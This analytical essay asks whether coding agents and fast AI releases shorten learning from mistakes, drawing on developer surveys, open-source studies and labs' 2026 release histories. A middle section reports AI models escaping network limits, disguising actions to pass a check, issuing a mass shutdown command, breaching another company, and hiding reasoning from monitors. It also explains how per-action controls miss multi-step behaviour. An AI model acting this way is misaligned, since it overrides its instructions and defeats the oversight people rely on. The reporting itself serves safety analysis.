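The asteroid arrives on the same day whatever the engineers do, but cheap building may bring the deadline for AI closer, because the agents that write code also speed up AI research. Competition may also push a lab to replace each model before it has finished learning from it. Suppose a serious fault takes three months of use to appear:

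| | Months to build | Months of use | Months to deadline | Trials completed | Trials long enough to show the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow building | 6 | 3 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Fast building | 0.25 | 3 | 36 | 11 | 11 |
| Fast building, earlier deadline | 0.25 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast building, earlier deadline, hurried use | 0.25 | 1 | 12 | 9 | 0 |

In this example, fast building helps the lab only if the deadline stays more than 13 months away. The lab in the last row runs more than twice as many trials as the slow builder but never sees the fault. It could run several models side by side, but each would still need three months of use.

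Lessons from a model just short of the dangerous level are more likely to carry over than lessons from earlier models. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) uses this idea to reconstruct an argument for OpenAI's strategy. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) If developing AI sooner makes the last stage slower, people lose early months, when they can learn little, and gain late ones, when they can learn a lot. One reader guessed that a pause would add about six early months but remove three late ones, so people would learn less overall if they learn more than twice as much in a late month as in an early one. Another guessed that they learn ten times as much. But a third objected that companies cannot just choose a slow last stage, and if AI agents speed up that stage as well, the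 late months may never come.

Barak's answer also depends on each model being only a little more capable than the one before. If cheap building lets a lab put a year's worth of improvements into a single new model, what people learned from the previous model will apply less well to the new one. The size of the increase in capability would then matter for the worst errors too.

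## Are software changes getting larger and failing more often?

The first two views lead to different predictions about ordinary software, where people can test them without risking a catastrophe. If cheap building makes steps larger, teams that use AI should be making bigger changes, and more of their releases should fail. If cheap building makes mistakes easier to undo, releases may fail at least as often as before, but each failure should do less harm. Researchers have surveyed developers, compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI, and watched agents extend their own programs. They have measured code far more often than failures, because a lot of code is public but most records of failed releases are not.

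### What developers told DORA

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024) drew on a yearly survey of people in technical jobs around the world. According to Google Cloud, which runs DORA, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 3.4% better code and 3.1% faster code review, but with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower stability. DORA measures throughput by how soon a finished change reaches users, how often a team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release, and instability by the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are themselves unplanned repairs.

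DORA (2024) responded by reminding teams to keep batches small and test thoroughly. It has since suggested that AI use is associated with instability partly because larger batches of code are harder to review. This is plausible, and batches would not have to grow much. If each change has a 1% chance of a fault, a release of 10 changes has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. Adding less than one more change would raise that chance by 7.2%, to 10.3%. The same increase would occur if releases stayed the same size and the chance of a fault in each change rose from 1% to 1.08%. These figures are only illustrative, because DORA's instability score comes from survey answers and isn't a literal failure rate. But they show that either slightly larger batches or slightly worse code could explain the 2024 result equally well.

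DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on survey responses from nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. This time, respondents who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput, but still reported higher instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

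People who think cheap building makes mistakes easier to undo could accept both findings. DORA counts quick recovery as part of throughput, so a team whose agents repaired every failed release within minutes could score well on throughput and badly on stability. DORA considered a similar argument, that teams using AI might fix bugs so fast that users hardly suffer. If that were true, instability should do less damage where people use AI heavily. But unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout, and DORA found no evidence that AI use weakened the association.

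This survey is the most direct test so far of the optimistic view, but it is not a strong one. Respondents described their own work at a single moment, and self-reports about AI can be badly wrong. In the 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, the developers thought the tools had made them 20% more efficient. The survey measured adoption by asking how much people relied on AI, how often they used it, and how much they trusted its output. A high score may partly reflect trust, and people who trust AI more may check its work less. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a team with constant breakdowns has good reason to ask an AI for help. DORA itself prefers to describe the results as comparisons between people, not effects of AI. The most common ways respondents used AI were chat and predictive text, so the survey provides little evidence about agents.

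Survey respondents also reported how many lines their latest change had, how many changes usually went into a release, and how long a typical task took. In teams that worked in small batches, AI use was associated with a larger improvement in products and less friction at work, but a slightly smaller gain in how effective people felt. Frequent rollbacks were associated with a larger benefit from AI for team performance, though DORA notes that relying on rollbacks does not directly reduce instability. These findings are good reasons for teams that use AI to keep their batches small, but they don't show that AI has made batches larger, which DORA offered only as a hypothesis.

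DORA does not seem to have published a 2026 edition of its survey by early December. Harvey's London conference talk, *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), presented the 2025 results. The best-known figures on AI and failed releases therefore still come from the summer of 2025, before much of the growth in what agents produce. DORA published a report on the financial return from AI in May. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes a dip in productivity for the first one to three months, followed by a rise.

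### Before and after in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, avoided the problems of self-reporting by measuring the code itself. It matched 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had never added a Cursor settings file. The researchers dated adoption by the first appearance of this file, in most cases between August 2024 and March 2025.

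The method, difference-in-differences, compares how the two groups changed over the same months. Suppose adopters' output rose by 50% while output in similar projects rose by 20%. The method relies on the assumption that adopters' output would also have risen by 20% without Cursor, so the estimated effect of Cursor is a 25% gain (150 divided by 120).

On average, adopters added 29% more lines of code a month than the comparison predicted, while the number of commits hardly changed. Much of the increase came in the first month, when they added several times the usual number of lines, and it disappeared after two months. Adopters also had a lasting 30% rise in warnings from a program that scans code for likely bugs, security holes and maintenance problems, and a lasting 42% rise in a score for how hard the code is to follow.

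Most of the extra warnings seem to have come from having more code. After adjusting for program size, the researchers found no clear effect of Cursor on warnings, though complexity was still about 9% higher. They think the added complexity slowed later work, but not enough to erase the gain within two months. They also suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

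*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin. The 401 projects where an agent was the first AI tool to leave a visible trace made 36% more commits and added 77% more lines than expected from the comparison. Another 117 projects had already used an AI code editor, and on average an agent barely changed their output. Complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second.

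A project may adopt an agent just as its developers are planning a burst of work, and matching it with similar projects can't fully correct for that. Agarwal and colleagues found some differences in warnings and complexity between adopters and their matches before adoption, and they had only 73 matches for the 117 projects that had used an AI editor. Many of the projects were also small, and half of the Cursor adopters had three contributors or fewer. Neither study counted failed releases, and scanner warnings are often harmless.

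### Thirty per cent more lines per commit

The two studies did not report the size of changes, but their figures imply it. If a project makes 1.3625 times as many commits and adds 1.7659 times as many lines, its average commit has

1.7659 / 1.3625 ≈ 1.30

times as many lines as before. The same division works for the other groups:

| Projects | Commits | Lines added | Implied lines per commit | Rough 95% range |
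|---|---|---|---|---|
| 806 that adopted Cursor | +3% | +29% | +25% | 0% to +57% |
| 401 whose first AI tool was an agent | +36% | +77% | +30% | +4% to +62% |
| 117 that already used an AI editor | +3% | −6% | −9% | −40% to +37% |

The ranges in the last column are calculated as if the errors in the two estimates were independent. A project with unusually many commits probably also has unusually many lines, so the true ranges should be narrower. Even so, the figures support some growth in the first two groups but don't establish how much, and in the third group they are consistent with growth, shrinkage or no change.

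An average increase of 30% can also result from different patterns. Suppose a project's developers used to make 100 commits a month, each of 50 lines. If they carry on as before and an agent adds 36 commits a month of about 106 lines each, the project's totals rise by roughly the amounts in the second row. The average commit grows by 30% because the agent's commits are about twice as large as the developers', which haven't changed in size.

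Software changes reach users in releases, which can each contain many commits. If the project in this example releases as often as it did before, each release now contains 77% more lines. If it releases 36% more often, each contains 30% more. If it releases 77% more often, releases are the same size as before. Neither study counted releases, so the figures don't show which of these happened. More lines also don't always mean more risk, because some may be tests that make the change safer.

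Demirer and colleagues' figures imply a much larger increase. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tool produced 17 times as many lines and 2.8 times as many commits, which works out to about six times as many lines per commit. However, the study followed individual developers, who may have moved work from one project to another, and its figures include the heaviest users. On present evidence, commits have probably grown where agents are new and in heavy use, by somewhere between a few per cent and several hundred per cent.

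### When each step makes the next one harder

Small steps help only if each one leaves code that the next can build on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents write such code, using 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. For each problem, an agent writes a program for the first checkpoint, then extends its own code to meet a new specification at each later one. It never sees the tests, and it starts each checkpoint with the code but no record of its earlier reasoning.

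In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching Python files, then has to add support for two other languages, more complicated searches, automatic corrections, and finally three more languages. An agent that assumed throughout its first version that every file would be in Python has a lot to rewrite, whereas one that kept each language's rules separate can just add rules for the new languages.

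Agents often added new features by enlarging functions that were already complicated, where a tidy programmer would have written new ones. (A function is a named piece of a program that does one job.) The researchers called this structural erosion and gave each function a weight,

weight = C × √L,

where C counts the independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that lies in functions with more than 10 paths.

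Suppose a program has one large function with 20 paths and 100 lines, giving it a weight of 200, and ten small functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each, giving each a weight of 16. Erosion is 200/360, or 56%. If an agent adds a feature by expanding the large function to 30 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 69%. If it instead adds three more small functions of the same size, erosion falls to 49%. Users might not notice any difference between the two versions, but a programmer who later had to find a fault in the code would.

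Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs, and the average number of functions with at least 10 paths rose from 3.6 to 23.7. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The share of programs that passed the tests of their main features fell from 65% at the first checkpoint to 36% at the last. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. Passing every test is a strict measure because later checkpoints repeat the earlier tests, so one early mistake can cause a failure at every later checkpoint.

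Orlanski and colleagues also sampled commits from 473 open-source Python projects written by people and found that erosion had risen in 53% of them. They calculate that it rose about five times as fast in the agents' programs, but this compares checkpoints, which always add a feature, with commits, which may only correct a spelling mistake. The agents also started from scratch, while many of the human projects were mature. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence for the fivefold difference in speed than for the agents' code being more tangled.

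The researchers also tried telling agents to avoid clutter and needless complexity. With this instruction, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but it also passed every test at fewer checkpoints (9.2%, down from 14.8%). Most models' code started out better but still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

No one reviewed these agents' code or asked them to tidy it, and labs have released stronger models since. The OpenAI team with the million-line program had seen bad patterns spread in a similar way until it set background agents to clean them up. Still, the benchmark shows a gap in the argument for small steps. An agent can make a long series of small changes, each easy to reverse at the time, and end up with a program whose faults are hard to trace. Reversing the last change would not help much, because the problem comes from all of them together.

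### What maintainers accepted

In real projects, people choose which tasks to give an agent and decide whether to accept the result. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests that five agents had produced for 489 popular Python projects by November 2025. Maintainers merged 77% of them. The share ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex, but the agents worked on different projects, so these figures don't reliably show which agent is best. Maintainers accepted pull requests for narrow, clearly defined tasks more readily than those that required a broad understanding of the program.

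The researchers then compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. The groups differed in several ways, including the scope of the changes and how they were reviewed, but most differences were too small to matter much in practice. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce a bug, or less likely, and most of the differences in bug risk could have been due to chance.

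This counts against the idea that agents' changes are generally larger and worse, but less than it might seem to, because maintainers had already rejected almost a quarter of the agents' submissions and the agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work. Some of the "human" code was probably AI-written too, because the researchers classed a pull request as human if it came from an ordinary account and showed no sign of an agent.

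Comparing individual pull requests also leaves out how many there are. If agents double the number of changes and each is as safe as before, users still encounter twice as many bugs. And merged changes have a good record partly because reviewers rejected the others. If open-source maintainers stopped reading agents' submissions, they could not count on the same results.

### Figures from companies that sell the tools

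Some companies automatically collect data, known as telemetry, from their customers' software systems. This data covers far more private code than academic researchers can see. But the companies sell products that measure, test or speed up software work, so they benefit when customers think they have a problem those products can fix.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports, from the company's own telemetry, that developers using AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. The company has also reported that the average pull request grew by 154%, review took 91% longer and bugs rose by 9%. The 154% figure is Faros AI's, although many articles attribute it to DORA's survey.

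The 154% increase is also odd, because twice as many pull requests, each two and a half times as large, would mean about five times as much code but 21% more completed tasks. Some of that code may be tests or automatically generated files, or a few very large pull requests may have raised the average. In either case, the typical change may have grown far less than 154%.

CircleCI, which sells automated testing, analysed more than 28 million runs of its customers' build and test processes. According to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, average throughput rose by 59% in a year, but almost all of the increase went to the top 5% of teams. CircleCI also concluded that AI-generated code breaks more often and takes longer to fix. When a test catches a fault before release, however, a longer repair harms nobody outside the team, so this finding does little to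 undermine the view that agents have made mistakes easy to undo.

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify revised its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to handle the extra code changes. This example can support both views, because the added volume put pressure on Spotify's safeguards and the company responded by making releases easier to reverse.

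### Failure rates by size of change

To decide between the first two views, researchers would need to know how often releases of each size fail in working products, before and after teams adopt agents. An overall failure rate isn't enough, because it can rise for different reasons. In this invented example, a team's failure rate goes from 8% to 11%:

| | Large releases, as a share of all releases | Small releases that fail | Large releases that fail | All releases that fail |
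|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
| After, if releases got larger | 40% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| After, if code got worse | 20% | 6.9% | 27.5% | 11% |

If a team's failure rate rose because its releases got larger, the team can return to its old rate by splitting them up again. If the code got worse, smaller releases would make faults easier to trace, but the team would also need better checks. DORA's surveys, the open-source studies and the vendors' published averages cannot show which of these causes is responsible.

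The researchers would also need to study similar teams that had not adopted agents, since a team may change its products, staff and testing at the same time as its tools. They would have to record how long each fault went unnoticed, how long it took to repair and what harm it did. Without those records, they could not test the optimistic view, which could hold even if failures became more common, as long as each one did less damage.

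Researchers would need about 1,500 releases from before adoption and 1,500 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 8% to 11%, at the usual 5% significance level. A team that releases once a week would take 29 years to produce each set. To detect a relative rise of only 7.2%, from 8% to about 8.6%, researchers would need some 36,000 releases in each set.

Large software companies and telemetry vendors could find out whether larger changes fail more often, though no single team could learn this from its own experience. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* links to separate measures of change failure rates and pull-request size, so at least one vendor already tracks both. DX would have to match each failure to the size of the change that caused it and let outside researchers see the result.

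## Do AI labs still release in small, reversible steps?

Companies rarely publish records of failed software releases, but AI labs announce their models and usually explain who can use them and when, so outsiders can see whether the labs take the small steps that some of them recommend. A lab can take smaller steps by releasing a model to a few people before everyone else and by making each model only a little more capable than the last. If it does only one of these, it may still be taking a large step.

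### GPT-2 and what it taught

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It released the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million weights, and let a few news outlets try a demonstration. It released the middle sizes in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the earlier ones.

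These steps were small but irreversible. Anyone could download and keep each version, so OpenAI could not take back a release, though it could still stop before the next stage. Its control over the next stage was also temporary, because by late August two Brown University graduates had trained and published their own full-size model.

Nolan (2025) writes in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and some suspected a publicity stunt.

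OpenAI came to think it had been too cautious. In 2023 it wrote that it wanted a "tight feedback loop" and would release less powerful systems to avoid having only one chance to get things right. In March 2025, *How we think about safety and alignment* set out this principle of iterative deployment more fully. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, which people can only practise for by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expected a long series of gradually more useful systems, and thought people could make each one safe by learning from the one before.

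Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who helped decide how to release GPT-2, objected that this got the history wrong. Nolan quotes him as calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He wrote that none of the caution came from a belief in sudden leaps. He suspected that the post was meant to set up a burden of proof under which people worried about a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

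The dates support Brundage's account of how OpenAI released the model. A company practicing for a single dramatic moment would have had little reason to publish four sizes over nine months. He and OpenAI also disagree about what the lack of harm shows. It may show that the caution was unnecessary, or only that nobody could know it was unnecessary until people had used the smaller versions, and both are usually true when a staged release goes well.

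OpenAI released GPT-2, a single system, in stages, whereas iterative deployment means learning from one system before releasing the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He doubted that OpenAI's models would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual releases can expose the public to harmful behaviour before anyone has fixed it. A lab can partly address this by letting its own staff encounter the behaviour first, as OpenAI did in 2026.

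### A model that OpenAI paused

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI had an unreleased model that could work on one problem by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company, and describes what followed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it got around limits on its internet access and posted its results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only inside the company. In another it tried to obtain other systems' private answers to a problem, and disguised what it was doing to get past an automatic check. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught any of this. Many of its controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss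 a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together produced a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. It also found that models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to remember better. It built a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop the work and alert the user. It also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

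OpenAI then replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop. It failed only because it timed out, so other people might have rated it as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious case of the model getting around the safeguards.

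OpenAI did better at tracing the cause than at the other three conditions for useful feedback. In the public posting case, the model had received conflicting instructions from OpenAI and from the website's own project, and it followed the wrong set. The discovery about forgotten instructions gave the engineers something specific to train, and the replay let them check whether the changes worked.

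The failure was also bearable, partly by luck. The model published a useful research result, but it might have published something confidential. OpenAI had limited how many people could use the model, but this did not limit what the model could reach. When a model can act by itself, internal use is not necessarily a small first step, because it may expose people outside the company to risk without their knowledge.

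People could learn from the error, but they noticed it too late to prevent it. The model spent an hour finding a way out, and nobody stopped it before it posted the results. In the case of the disguised action, OpenAI could easily tell what the model was doing because the model's comments to the user and its written reasoning described it.

OpenAI could revoke the access but could not undo all of its effects. It quickly closed the public post, which described a better way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, but other people competing at this task had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the post, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, which had found it and used the idea. This did no harm, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous result either.

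These details come from OpenAI, which did not publish the number of incidents or the date of the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that many people in AI safety praised the company for pausing a valuable system and publishing what it had learned, while others mocked it. The account is reasonable evidence that a lab can learn from a limited trial and fix the problems it finds.

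But a pause depends on someone deciding to stop. The day after OpenAI published its account, it disclosed a separate and worse incident in which models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May and June but did not stop the tests.

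### From a few partners to everyone

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the most capable of which is Sol, to a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the US government had asked for the limited preview, and that this should not become normal practice because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026). The public release began on 9 July, after a federal evaluation.

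OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with ordinary work. Twenty partners can quickly tell whether the safeguards keep refusing harmless requests. They are less useful for testing misuse, because OpenAI chose partners it trusted. They would probably also miss rare faults. If a fault affected one customer in a hundred during the preview, the chance that at least one of 20 partners would encounter it would be about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Before the preview, OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to defeat the safeguards.

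On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The restriction gave the software industry time to prepare.

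Anthropic had said that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released two versions of a newer model. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, with plans to expand access later.

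OpenAI slowed down before releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also delayed a large training run for later versions until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

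OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses went first so that they could address vulnerabilities, but a few days is very little time for that. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen that access later. This second restriction probably matters more.

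| Model | Limited release | General release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 (smallest size) | November 2019 (full size) | Almost nine months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Nine weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Promised for the following days | Days |

OpenAI's limited releases were much shorter in 2026 than in 2019, although the 2026 models could do much more harm. A fault that took a month of outside use to appear would not have shown up during either of the 2026 previews. But four cases are too few to establish a trend, and labs now test models far more thoroughly before anyone outside sees them.

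OpenAI did carry lessons from one model to the next. After the Hugging Face breach, it built a test that tempted models to attack the systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. But OpenAI also reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating thoughts into its written reasoning, and it sometimes succeeded in evading the monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI had relied partly on reading such reasoning to understand its long-running model, so it got better at preventing a known failure but lost some of its ability to notice new ones.

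### More releases, but not smaller steps

Labs release models much more often than they used to. OpenAI took more than a year to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and almost three years to get from there to GPT-4, with smaller updates in between. In 2026 it launched Astra eight weeks after the public release of GPT-5.6. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview and Fable 5 in about four months. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) mentions that Fable 5.1 was already on sale by early September. Model names are only a rough guide to release frequency, because each company decides which updates get a new number.

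Releasing more often makes each step smaller only if progress does not speed up as well. If a lab's models improve by *g* points a year on some scale and the lab makes *n* releases a year, the average gain per release is *g/n*. These figures are invented:

| | Gain per year | Releases per year | Average gain per release | Weeks between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
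| More frequent releases | 12 | 12 | 1 | 4.3 |
| More frequent releases and faster progress | 36 | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |

If a lab releases three times as often and progress continues at the same rate, each step is smaller, as Trager recommended. If the rate of progress also triples, each step is as large as before, and people have a third of the time to learn from it. Coding agents make the second case more likely, because labs use them to speed up research as well as to build products.

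In hacking, at least, AI models improved a lot from one release to the next in 2026. In June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had found flaws in two major web browsers but had not, on its own, turned them into a complete working attack. About ten weeks later, the company reported that Astra had built a complete attack on a well-protected browser. Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Opus 4.6, a model only two months older, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

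Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built Astra with its largest training run so far, and that Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it a "generational leap". Brockman was promoting a product, but OpenAI's safety overview also describes a "significant step up" in hacking ability, which is less obviously a selling point.

A jump like this can come from fairly gradual progress. Suppose an attack has ten stages and a model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each stage 80% of the time completes the attack in about 11% of attempts, and a successor that succeeds at each stage 95% of the time completes it in about 60%. Measurements of single stages would show steady improvement, but the owner of the system under attack would face a danger that had hardly existed a few months earlier.

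OpenAI may therefore be right that progress is continuous, but people may still have little chance to practise dealing with a slightly weaker version of a dangerous ability. The labs still widen access in steps, but each new model can greatly increase what users can do.

### Which releases a lab can take back

In June 2026 Anthropic had to withdraw a model the public was already using. Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it began shutting off both models for all users that day.

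The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless requests. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

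The rollback succeeded, whether or not the order was wise, because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled and customers could go back to its older models, which the order did not affect. The timing also helped, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. After a year, the same order would have been far more disruptive. But even an immediate withdrawal would not have undone what people had already done with the model.

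A lab that publishes a model's weights gives up even this much control. Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, announced its Kimi K3 model in mid-July and later published the weights, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports. Before publishing them, Moonshot could have withdrawn the model, as Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, but now it can only correct faults in later models. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by The Decoder, warned that the growing hacking abilities of such open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

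Removing material about cyberattacks from an open model's training data may not make the model much less dangerous. Suppose a lab's last model scored 30% on a hacking test and its next one would score 90%. If removing the material lowers that to 80%, the lab has prevented only a sixth of the increase.

If a lab is going to publish a model's weights, it makes sense to remove some knowledge from the model during training as a precaution. Anthropic can add a filter to Fable 5 because every request passes through its servers, but someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Removing knowledge is harder to get around, though people who have the weights can train the model further on whatever the lab removed.

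Open weights also help people find faults. Outsiders can study how the model works without the lab's permission, and defenders everywhere can use it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued after the attack on his company that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively". For a model as weak as GPT-2, this help was probably worth losing the ability to withdraw it. The trade is much worse for a model that can break into well-protected systems, because people may discover the harm too late to stop it.

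Publishing weights also reduces what other labs gain by staging their releases. The AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap held for hacking, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The gap may be wider for hacking, since The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at it. Either way, Anthropic could give defenders some months to repair their software, but it could not permanently prevent others from getting the same ability.

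### Why labs release in stages

Labs have reasons besides caution for giving a model to a few people first. OpenAI did so with GPT-5.6 to comply with a restriction it publicly objected to.

Limited computing power explains some of the other restrictions. OpenAI offered an especially fast version of Sol only to selected customers while it added capacity. Anthropic capped how much subscribers could use Fable 5, its most expensive model, during its first week back. But limited computing power cannot explain why Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to a small group. The two share the same underlying model and should cost about the same to run. A shortage might help explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, when that model had no public version.

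Since GPT-2, people have suspected companies of marketing when they call a model too dangerous to sell, because the warning also advertises how capable the model is. Such announcements are easy to make, so they are weaker evidence of caution than delays are. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new security rules had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing it covered. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of hacking concerns.

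OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public, since it slowed down only after a breach that embarrassed it and drew the attention of several state attorneys general. Seeking publicity would still be an odd reason to hold back a large training run.

The reason for a slow release matters because some reasons disappear. Scarce computing power, like a high build cost, can slow the release of a dangerous model by accident, but only until the lab buys more chips. Government pressure can fade when officials change their minds.

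Releasing a model in stages makes people safer only if the lab would stop when a stage went badly, whatever its reason for staging the release. Anthropic made wider access to Mythos-class models depend on its safeguards, and OpenAI tested its long-running model again before restoring access. By contrast, OpenAI announced on the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview that general release would follow within weeks, and with Astra it promised general release within days. It could still have changed its mind, as it had in August. But once a company has promised its customers a date, its staff need stronger evidence to argue for a delay, which is close to the burden of proof that Brundage warned about.

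## Can checking speed up as much as building?

A company that promises its customers a release date limits what it can learn before that date. This limit matters less if coding agents speed up checking as much as building. The best examples of mistakes that are easy to undo, such as the faults Bun's tests caught, are ones a computer can find within hours. Many other errors take longer to show up, for various reasons.

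Some errors appear as soon as a computer runs the right test, so developers can find them sooner with more computing power. Others appear only after many people have used the product. Still others take months to appear, because the harm takes that long to develop in each person it affects.

Suppose a change takes 10 weeks to build and 4 weeks to run through automated tests. After release, rare faults take 2 weeks of public use to appear, and slow harms take 26 weeks. Now suppose agents make the building and the automated testing ten times as fast.

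| What the team waits for | Before agents | With agents | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine tests | 14 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 10 times |
| Machine tests and rare faults | 16 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 4.7 times |
| Machine tests, rare faults and slow harms | 40 weeks | 27.4 weeks | 1.5 times |

Before agents, a team that waited for evidence of slow harms took about three times as long as one that waited only for machine tests. With agents, it takes almost twenty times as long, so a team with competitors has much more reason not to wait.

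### Replaying old conversations

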